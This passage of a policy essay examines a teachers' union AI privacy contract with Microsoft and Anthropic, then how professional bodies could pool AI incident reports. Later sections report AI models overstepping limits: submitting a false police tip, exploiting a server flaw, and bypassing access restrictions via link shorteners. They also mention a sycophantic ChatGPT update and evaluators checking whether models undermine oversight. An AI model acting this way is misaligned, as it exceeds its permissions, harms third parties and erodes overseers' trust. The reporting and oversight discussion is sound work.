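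| 10. After the contract | The bans on training and selling data are permanent | Some other duties can end after two years |

The ban on training is the strictest promise. A company may not use students' prompts, essays or uploaded files to train, test or improve a model, even after removing the names. It may not use them to generate artificial training examples either. The ban covers data collected before the company signed. It also limits what a company can learn from how students use its products, which matters for any feedback channel.

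The exception is for safety and security. For example, if a student tells a school chatbot that they want to hurt themselves, the company may use the message to raise an alert and to improve the filter that detects such messages, but not to improve the chatbot in general. If anyone questions this, the company has to show that it used no more data than it needed and kept it no longer than necessary.

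The rules are looser for technical data about how a product runs, known as "telemetry". Once a company has removed anything that could reasonably identify a student or teacher, it may use this data to fix faults and improve products, but not to train generative models. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points out that researchers have often identified people from supposedly anonymous data. The article imagines an AI tool linking a student's essay about a family row on holiday in Maine to a teacher's separate request for help with a letter about the parents' divorce. The example shows how identification works, but it doesn't fit the telemetry clause well because essays and prompts are protected data under the Standard. The clause's weakness is that the company decides, at least at first, whether the data still identifies anyone.

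Under Principle 4, an AI system may not make decisions for teachers or students without allowing for meaningful human review. Companies may not offer students features that simulate friendship or aim to create emotional dependence. They must also let schools switch off AI agents for students. Agents that act outside the company's own systems, for example by making purchases, must stay off until an administrator turns them on.

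Principle 4 also lists forbidden uses, such as grading without human review, disciplinary decisions and predicting behaviour through surveillance. The Academy promises to teach educators not to do these things. The World Socialist Web Site objects that the sharpest prohibitions therefore fall on teachers and impose nothing on Microsoft, and that the union is left policing its own members. The first objection is largely right about the list, but the rest of Principle 4 does bind Microsoft. The second goes too far, since the Standard gives the Academy no power to discipline teachers.

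The Standard relies on independent certificates for most of its auditing. Microsoft lacks ISO 42001, the certificate specifically for managing AI, and expects to get it by the end of 2027, almost 16 months into a two-year agreement. The independent study in Principle 8 may be more informative. The company pays for it, but the Academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the methods and publication.

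### Does a district have to ask?

Accounts of the Microsoft deal conflict on whether it covers schools automatically. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, even if the district did nothing. Sparks also reported that they would apply to existing contracts from that date. But the AFT announced that districts "can incorporate" the protections into their agreements, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that districts could add them.

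The contract's principles apply to the products that a company supplies to a school customer "who has opted in". The company must make the protections available on request within 90 days of signing, which for Microsoft meant by 6 December 2026. A district therefore has to ask for the protections, and it can enforce them once they are part of its own agreement.

Asking for the terms should be easy, because Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a two-page fact sheet, offers them to every American district from 1 November without the district having to renegotiate or renew its contract. Smith may have meant that Microsoft would treat every district's data the same way, which is plausible because running two sets of rules for one product is a nuisance. A district that never adds the terms might then get the same treatment, but it couldn't sue under the Standard if that treatment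 changed.

Anthropic's deal is less clear. *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the union's announcement that the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The terms took effect on 10 November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). Yet Anthropic's agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's. Automatic coverage could still come from Anthropic's standard terms for districts. A district's lawyer would want to find the protections in the district's own agreement before relying on them.

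The practical change for Claude for Teachers may be small, because Anthropic had already promised in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* not to train models on the product's data. Anthropic has now also made a commitment to an outside body, which can object publicly if the company breaks it.

### Who can enforce it

A district that has added the terms can end its contract if the company commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The district can also seek any damages its agreement or the law allows. The Standard sets no penalties of its own, so any cap on damages in the district's agreement presumably still applies.

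The Academy can enforce the commitments too, but it must take several steps before withdrawing recognition from a company. The two sides first discuss a remedy, and the company gets a reasonable time to carry it out. The Academy can't expel a company for an unfinished remedy if the company is working on it diligently. If they disagree about whether there was a breach, senior people from both sides must meet. The Academy or the AFT may revoke the company's participation and announce it only after these steps, and the company normally gets five business days to comment on the announcement's wording first. The company must post the revocation on its own public trust page. In an emergency, such as illegal use of student data, the Academy, the union or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop it.

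The contract gives parents, students and individual teachers no remedies. A parent who thinks a company has misused a child's data would have to persuade the district to act, or rely on existing law. But if a district or user sues the Academy or the union over harm that a covered product caused, the company must defend the case and pay any damages the court awards.

The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing, and a company can leave earlier with 60 days' notice. Its promise not to train on data it already holds would still apply afterward, and a district would keep the terms of its own contract, at least until that contract ended.

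Two of the principles conflict on how long a company must report data breaches after a contract ends, which will cause trouble if anyone tests them in court. Under Principle 9, the duty lasts as long as the company holds a school's data. Under Principle 10, it ends after two years or when the company no longer holds the data, whichever comes first. If hackers took old student records from the company three years after a district had left, the company would have to tell the district under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10.

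A breach may be harder to detect than to prove, because nobody at a school district can tell whether a model trained on its students' essays. As its main safeguard, the Standard lets the Academy ask for a yearly statement, signed by a senior officer of the company, that no such training took place. A false statement would expose the company to serious legal risk. But the company provides this statement, and many of the other documents, only on request. A district with one IT manager will depend heavily on the Academy to make these requests.

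### Products and companies outside the Standard

The Standard covers generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose products for productivity, communication, search, cloud computing and similar uses, even when schools license them. The World Socialist Web Site interprets this as excluding Microsoft 365, Copilot, Teams and Azure, which schools use every day.

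That is probably right for most uses of those products. A teacher who asks a general office assistant to shorten a student's behaviour report would rely on the district's ordinary contract and federal privacy law, not on the Standard. However, the definition covers individual features as well as whole products, so a lesson-planning feature inside a general program could qualify. Teachers will struggle to tell which features qualify, and may assume that everything from Microsoft does.

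The definition also requires an agreement between the school body and the company. Anthropic offers Claude for Teachers free to individual educators it has verified, so a teacher who signs up alone, in a district with no agreement, appears to have no protection under the Standard. According to Sparks, Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might break the federal law on education records. The Standard also covers only generative AI, so it excludes older software that predicts which students will drop out, although such software can affect a child's schooling at least as much as a chatbot.

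OpenAI has not signed, as far as the public record shows. In September Weingarten said that both OpenAI and Anthropic were willing and might sign soon. When Anthropic signed in November, the union mentioned OpenAI in its announcement only as a founding partner of the Academy. Many students already use ChatGPT at home, and no contract with a school would cover that use.

The Standard contains little on model-level risks. It requires companies to publish the known limitations and failure modes of their school products, keep that information current, run fairness tests and let schools disable agents. It doesn't require that outside experts test the underlying models for deception or dangerous capabilities, and it gives the union no say over which models a company releases. A teachers' union might not be the right body to judge such tests, but it could ask for proof that somebody competent had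 done them.

### The companies' money

Critics attacked the partnership well before there was a contract. Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) described the exchange as training money for the union and a chance for the companies to make inroads into schools. Unions usually bargain with the employer, but a post on thewire.educators.nyc, written by and for New York educators, complained that the union had announced the vendors' $23 million while it still had no agreement with the city about AI in schools.

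A labour blog complains in its chronology, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), that it found no AFT press release about the union's December 2023 partnership with Microsoft, and no public account of who paid for union leaders to attend the events that Microsoft was due to host. The World Socialist Web Site adds that members did not vote on the Standard or have any say in it.

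The contract makes the conflict of interest worse. The Standard describes itself as a "seal of excellence", and the Academy helps decide whether a company keeps the seal. By the World Socialist Web Site's figures, Microsoft provides about 54% of the Academy's budget. If the Academy expelled Microsoft, it would publicly shame its largest funder and might have to lay off trainers. The AFT can also revoke the seal, and its income from members' dues makes it less dependent on Microsoft. But Weingarten signed the contract for the Academy while she was president of the union, so the two bodies are unlikely to disagree.

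The union replies that nobody else was protecting students. Weingarten said at the Academy's launch that the union was working with the companies "in the absence of rules of the game", according to Digital Journal. When announcing the Microsoft deal in September, Weingarten argued that anything short of legally enforceable terms would be a wish list. The union has a strong case. Gioino explains that the federal law on children's online privacy requires a parent's consent before companies collect data from children under 13, but it is more than two decades older than generative AI and doesn't cover how companies train models. A broader bill on children's online safety passed the Senate in 2024 but has since stalled.

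That explains why the union wanted a contract, but not why it needed the companies' money. It could have asked for the same terms without the money, although the working relationship may have made the talks easier.

Some evidence suggests that the funding hasn't swayed the union. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on companion chatbots for under-16s, which would take customers away from the Academy's funders. OpenAI gave 20 times as much as Anthropic and still has no seal. But three companies are too few to settle the question, and a funded union may also hold back in ways outsiders never see, such as asking for less in negotiations. The general-purpose exclusion could be a concession of this kind, though a union with no outside funding might have had to accept it too.

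The independent study suggests a better arrangement for the whole Academy. The companies could keep paying, but through a fund they can't withdraw from when the Academy criticises them, and people they don't choose could decide who keeps the seal.

### Whether students should use it at all

Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the union's effort but thinks the agreement avoids the main question of whether schools should use student-facing AI at all, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026). Its executive director, Josh Golin, sees no evidence that these products teach children effectively and growing evidence that they undermine learning. Fairplay wants schools to stop using all generative AI products for five years until somebody can show that they are safe and useful. In April more than 250 child-safety experts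 and groups had called for a moratorium in schools.

Golin also worries that schools could take the Standard's seal as proof that a product is safe and effective, and that politicians could take the contract as a reason not to legislate. Golin thinks regulators should enforce the contract because schools are in no position to do so. A law could bind every company and let state attorneys general and families sue, whereas the contract does none of this and lets a company leave in 60 days. Weingarten doesn't dispute the need for a law and has said that the union will keep pressing for one.

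The argument for a pause doesn't depend on Golin's strong claim that there is no evidence of benefit. A company could keep every promise in the Standard and still sell a tool that leaves children worse at writing. Even the independent study looks at how products perform for different groups of students, such as those with disabilities, not at whether anyone learns more.

The union and its critics agree on more than this suggests. New York City and Los Angeles both announced bans on student-facing AI the week before the Microsoft deal, and Weingarten supported both. New York's ban lasts a year and covers elementary, middle and most high schools. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting it. The Standard is compatible with such bans and may help districts carry them out, because it requires companies to let districts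 switch AI off by age and grade. It sets conditions for schools that have already decided to use AI, and its seal is not advice to buy.

### Where the union's leverage came from

Many software vendors ignored the extension centres, which had little business to offer them. Microsoft and Anthropic spent months negotiating with the AFT, although the union doesn't buy classroom software either.

The union's influence comes partly from its members. Teachers decide whether to use a tool the district has bought, and a union that speaks for 1.8 million people can recommend a product or campaign against it. The companies wanted their goodwill. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's work with schools and non-profits, said the company could only help teachers "if teachers, students and school systems trust us".

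The union could also influence the buyers, because school districts are public bodies whose leaders answer to voters, many of them parents. New York City adopted a version of the union's framework for limiting screens and AI in the early years, so companies could see that the union's views affected what districts would allow.

The bans in New York and Los Angeles added public pressure by reminding companies what they could lose, and may have helped bring Anthropic to sign in November. But they came only days before the signing, so they can't explain why the talks with Microsoft began, and Anthropic had already committed itself to the principles in July.

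The companies also gave up fairly little by agreeing to the terms. Microsoft's fact sheet describes them as principles the company "has long championed", and Anthropic already kept teachers' data out of training. The terms did not cover the products that matter most to Microsoft's business. A union can probably get a company to put its existing good practice in writing more easily than it can get the company to give up something valuable.

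Hospital unions are the closest equivalent to teachers' unions. The AFT also represents nurses and other health workers, whose employers buy AI tools for patient records, and patients worry about privacy as much as parents do. A nurses' union could adapt the school contract to protect patients and ask the makers of AI scribes to sign it. The contract would need to cover the general-purpose tools that staff use for patient notes, or it would miss much of the risk.

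The American Medical Association has a strong public voice and clearly demands that developers accept liability for autonomous systems. It has no employer to bargain with, and hospitals do much of the buying, but it could publish model contract terms and name the companies that accept them. Developers would be more likely to refuse liability than a promise about data, because liability would cost them far more.

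Lawyers in small firms buy their own tools, a few licences at a time. A bar association could combine their buying power by keeping the list of vetted tools that Walter proposed and admitting only vendors that accept its terms. A regulator could impose terms without bargaining by requiring licensed firms to use only tools whose vendors accept them. Vendors would then have to agree or lose all those firms as customers. Such a requirement would be a heavy use of the regulator's power, and it could leave small firms with fewer and more expensive products.

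Charity umbrella groups have the least bargaining power, because their members use free tools or discounted licences and a company would lose little if they left. A supplier such as Infoxchange, which already serves many charities, is better placed to ask for terms on their behalf. For small organisations, the most useful feature of the school contract is that someone else has negotiated the terms and a manager only has to ask for them. Such a supplier could offer charities the same arrangement.

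## Could these bodies tell AI companies what goes wrong?

The school contract sets out what Microsoft and Anthropic may do, but it gives them little information about what their products get wrong in a classroom. Companies monitor their own systems, but the monitors miss many problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Associations, unions and charity networks hear from people who use AI at work every day, so they could collect what their members notice and pass it on. For this to work, the reports would need enough detail for a company to act on, and the company would need a reason to read them.

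### What an engineer can use

A complaint that "the chatbot got it wrong" gives the company almost no useful information. An engineer usually has to reproduce a fault before fixing it, and that requires the prompt, the answer and the exact version of the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports identify both the model and the version of the system around it.

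For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting AI faults. Developers said they need to know how the user reached the model and, because laws differ from place to place, where the user was. For example, people can use Claude on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product, and it has modes that change how it works. A solicitor using a legal research tool may not know whose model is inside it. The most useful detail to report might be the date and time of the answer, so that the vendor can look up what it was running.

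The setting and the harm help a company decide how urgent a fault is. The company also needs to know how often people do the task, so that it can tell a rare error from a common one. A GP whose ambient scribe misheard a dose might write: "At 10.40 on 12 May I said fifteen milligrams and the note said fifty. I corrected it before signing. I use the scribe for about 30 consultations a day and have seen this twice in a month." If the GP worked 20 days that month, that is two errors in about 600 consultations.

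Existing forms rarely collect all this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity groups and incident databases. One required four answers and another up to 20, but most collected only the model's name or left other technical details to a free-text box. Many AI researchers who look for faults did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so a food-bank manager is unlikely to find them. None of the 32 organisations consulted was a professional association, union or peak body for people who use AI at work.

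### Reports, tests, councils and surveys

| Channel | What the company learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Real failures, including ones nobody predicted | Failures that nobody noticed, and how common each one is |
| Tests written by practitioners | How every new model scores on the same realistic cases | Failures the writers did not think of, and what users do with the answers |
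| Advisory councils | How the work is done and whether a planned product would fit | Most individual cases |
| Surveys | How many people use a tool, and for what | The prompt, the answer and the version |

Practitioners can help write tests for AI models, as 262 physicians across 60 countries did for OpenAI's HealthBench. They wrote the marking schemes for judging models' replies in its 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average score within a year. But their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. These results predate today's models, but a good average score can still hide a dangerous weakness.

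The work averaged about 19 conversations per physician. A law society could find a few hundred members to do the same for legal questions. Members would invent the cases, so they would not have to reveal anything about clients, and the society would not need the companies' permission. It could test each product its members use, publish the scores and keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group did something similar on a small scale when it put tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot.

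Tests and reports work best together. A report can reveal a fault that no test-writer expected. The association can then write a test question based on it, so that the company can check whether the fault comes back in a later version.

An advisory council is better for discussing a product before it is finished. A dozen practitioners can explain why a GP will not read a two-page warning between patients. But they see few cases beyond their own, and a company that appoints its own council can choose people who like its products.

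Surveys can measure how often people use a tool, which incident reports don't show. Australia's National AI Centre uses surveys, interviews and focus groups with organisations ranging from large enterprises to not-for-profits. Between July and September 2026 its topics were risk assessment and AI agents, according to its *AI best practice and guidance program*. The Centre uses the results to shape its guidance and shares them with other parts of government. It does not list AI companies among the recipients, although they could use the same evidence.

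### A hospital and its scribe

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for systems that collect many individual reports about one AI product, look for patterns and act on them. In a June 2026 version of the paper, they wrote that they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A professional association could still have a small or private arrangement with a company.

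Their closest real example is a hospital system that collected reports from healthcare workers about an AI scribe. Each report could include the worker's comments, the scribe's text and the history of edits, so the company could compare the mistake with the correction. One report might concern a single wrong dose, but several might show that the scribe tends to make errors with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital system gave the company feedback and gave its clinicians advice that would help them even if the company changed nothing.

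The hospital was a customer, so the vendor had a commercial reason to listen. Most associations could not offer that incentive, but they could combine reports from hundreds of practices that use the same scribe.

Public complaints sometimes get a fault fixed without any organisation behind them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everybody and made for entertaining posts. Errors about the rules on Guardian's Allowance affect far fewer people and will not go viral, so a benefits charity may be the only body that sees enough cases to notice them.

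### What aviation and medicine worked out

Since 1975 American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it because the FAA decided that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them.

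The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects reporters' identities. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy, then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, although reports of accidents and crimes go to the authorities with the names left in. According to the FAA, confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

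Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it may record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

NASA removes the names from urgent information and sends it promptly to the FAA, and it publishes its findings regularly. An advisory committee from the aviation world reviews how well the system works, so a council can either oversee a reporting channel or replace one. The duty to respond is weaker, because the FAA's undertaking to correct the defects that reports reveal appears only in guidance without legal force. But the FAA can change the rules for airlines and airports, whereas an association that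 collected AI reports would have to persuade somebody else to act.

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting drug side effects in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Doctors who report a side effect usually attribute the harm to the drug and not to themselves, so protection from discipline matters less here and the duty to respond matters more. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the regulator about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the regulator can require new warnings.

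Side-effect reports do not prove that a product caused the harm, because people also fall ill by chance. The American system for vaccines therefore compares how often people report a condition with how often it normally occurs. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. A higher rate than normal leads to further research.

AI reports would resemble both kinds. A solicitor who reported filing an invented case would be admitting fault, like a pilot who reports breaking a rule, whereas one who caught the case before filing would only be describing a faulty product. An association could therefore begin by asking members to report errors they caught, since these carry little professional risk and reveal just as much about the tool. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect such near misses,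 but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

### From two reports to twenty

Suppose an association has 20,000 members who each use an AI tool 200 times a year, or 4 million uses in total. If the tool causes a certain harm once in every 100,000 uses, it will cause about 40 cases a year. If members report 5% of them, the association receives two reports. These figures are invented, but they show how a single body might hear about only a few of the cases in which a tool harms its members' clients or patients.

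Two reports a year are too few to show a trend. Even if the tool had not changed, the association would have a 14% chance of receiving four or more in a year, so a doubling could easily be luck. A fault that lasted two months before the vendor replaced the model would probably produce no reports.

| | One association | Ten associations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 4 million | 40 million |
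| Cases of harm | 40 | 400 |
| Reports, at 5% | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of no reports about a fault that lasts two months | 72% | 4% |
| Chance that a year's reports reach double the average by luck | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

The chances are based on cases occurring independently and at a steady rate, and on all ten associations' members using the same tool. If only a quarter of the members used it, the pooled total would be five reports instead of 20, which is why a report has to name the product.

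Pooling reports also helps to locate a fault. If solicitors, GPs and charity advisers all find that their tools drop the word "not" from summaries of long documents, the fault is probably in a model those tools share. If only GPs report it, their scribe software is a more likely cause.

Alternatively, the association could raise the reporting rate. If members reported 25% of cases, it would receive ten reports without any partners. That rate is hard to reach with a website form, but easier with a button in the software that saves the prompt, the answer and the version. An association negotiating with a vendor could ask for such a button, which would cost the vendor little.

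An increase in reports does not show how common a harm is, because publicity can lead people to report more cases, as with invented citations in court. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar bias in public databases of AI incidents that rely on news stories. These databases capture only a fraction of the harm, and over-represent dramatic events reported in English compared with slow and diffuse ones. Estimating the true rate would require a random sample of documents.

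### What stands in the way

Confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle. A lawyer cannot send a client's file to an AI company, and a GP cannot send a patient's notes. Deleting the names may not be enough to protect the client or patient. Lawyers and GPs can often rebuild the case with invented facts and see whether the tool makes the same mistake. If it does, they can safely report it with a prompt that reproduces the fault. If it does not, they may have to choose between sending a vague report and sending none.

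Some of the evidence is illegal to possess, so a teacher or social worker who finds that an AI tool has produced a sexual image of a child may commit an offence by attaching it to a report. Few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared offered guidance on this. Their own form, FLARE-AI, begins with a question about such material and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

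Fear of discipline can also discourage people from reporting. The State Bar of California would be poorly suited to collecting reports because it also suspends lawyers. A voluntary association has no such power, but a court might order it to hand over its files, so it would be safest if it kept no record of who had reported, as NASA does. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. A regulator could help by promising, as the FAA does, not to use reports against the people who sent them, with exceptions for serious harm.

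An association that overcame all this might still get no answer, as the extension centres found when they took complaints to the vendors of electronic records. Laws on AI incidents do not solve the problem because they require companies to report only serious cases, and only to the authorities. Under the EU AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's law also generally allows 15 days, but mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. A chatbot's wrong answer about a benefit would rarely qualify under either law, even if it cost a family a month's rent.

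Companies have shown some willingness to receive reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of FLARE-AI, a reporting form that needs only six answers and can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, even when several models could have the same fault. It is therefore worth sending a report to all the developers at once, though the form cannot make them fix the fault.

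To press AI companies for replies, an association could publish a table of the faults it had reported, with the date it sent each one and the date the company answered. The table would embarrass companies that ignored reports and show members which vendors respond. If the association kept a list of recommended tools, it could require vendors to answer pooled reports within, say, 30 days. A regulator could write the same condition into its rules for licensed firms. Before publishing a security flaw, the association should give the company time to repair it, because attackers could use the details.

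### A false tip in Philadelphia

An AI system can affect people who don't use it and who may not know it has affected them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

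CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant that nobody had reason to ask where the tip came from.

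A better form for reporting AI faults would not have helped, because the police could not report something they had not noticed. Their site was also not a customer's workplace, so no users' association would have heard about it. The information had to come from Anthropic, which had the record of what its model had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and says it notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

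Here a peak body could pass information from AI companies to its members. If an association of police forces had an agreed contact at each AI company, a company that found a false tip could warn the association immediately. The association could then ask every force with an online tip form to check its spam folder for the same period, and tell the company how many more false tips they found without revealing which cases they concerned. It could also press companies to make their agents identify themselves when they submit a form, so that staff would know whom to contact.

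### Outside evaluators, inside the companies

In autumn 2026 AI companies began to let outsiders examine their models from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about a model's safety would help malicious people or competitors if published, so the company shows it to independent evaluators, who publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has access similar to an employee's.

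On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrow but covers things users cannot see. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look at training, testing and OpenAI's internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

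These arrangements have their own limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

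METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. That is more than an association usually gets from a vendor, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

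An evaluator inside a company can examine a model's training and compare its behaviour across thousands of tests. Apollo's and Transluce's plans don't include watching a GP accept an AI scribe's draft or finding out whether a volunteer acted on a wrong answer. A professional association can learn what happened to the patient or client, but it can't find out why the model failed or whether the company already knew.

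Associations and evaluators could help each other. Suppose five associations find that a model's summaries keep leaving out exceptions, and the company does not reply to their reports. They could send the pooled reports to METR, which might be able to check whether the company's own tests had found the same fault, if its agreement with the company allowed that. METR could then confirm the fault publicly without releasing confidential evidence. Evaluators would also learn which everyday failures their tests should include. Agreements between companies and evaluators would have to allow questions from outside.

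### What members would notice

Reports work best for faults that a professional recognises at once, such as an invented case, a wrong dose or an outdated benefit rule. They can also show that a tool has become worse since an update, because people who use it every day notice the difference.

They can reveal some model-level risks too. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. An IT manager at a law firm could find something similar in an agent's logs and report that the agent had ignored a restriction, without knowing the term "model-level risk". One firm would probably blame its settings, but that explanation would no longer work if 20 firms with different settings reported the same behaviour.

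Other harms are invisible to any one person. An AI scribe can omit something a patient mentioned and still produce a note that reads well. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm cannot see whether it refuses similar applicants of another race less often, though pooled reports could reveal a pattern if they included applicants' race and finances. A profession's gradual loss of skill is even harder to detect, since no single day's work shows it. An association would need to test its members' unaided work repeatedly, because members are unlikely to report that they are getting worse at their jobs.

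Reports are least useful for catching the dangers that most worry safety researchers. A model that behaves well in ordinary work and deceives its developer only in rare circumstances may produce no complaints until it does serious damage. Complaints also wouldn't reveal that a model can help somebody make a weapon, because a person who wanted that help and got it has no reason to report it. Companies and outside evaluators have to look for that ability before release.
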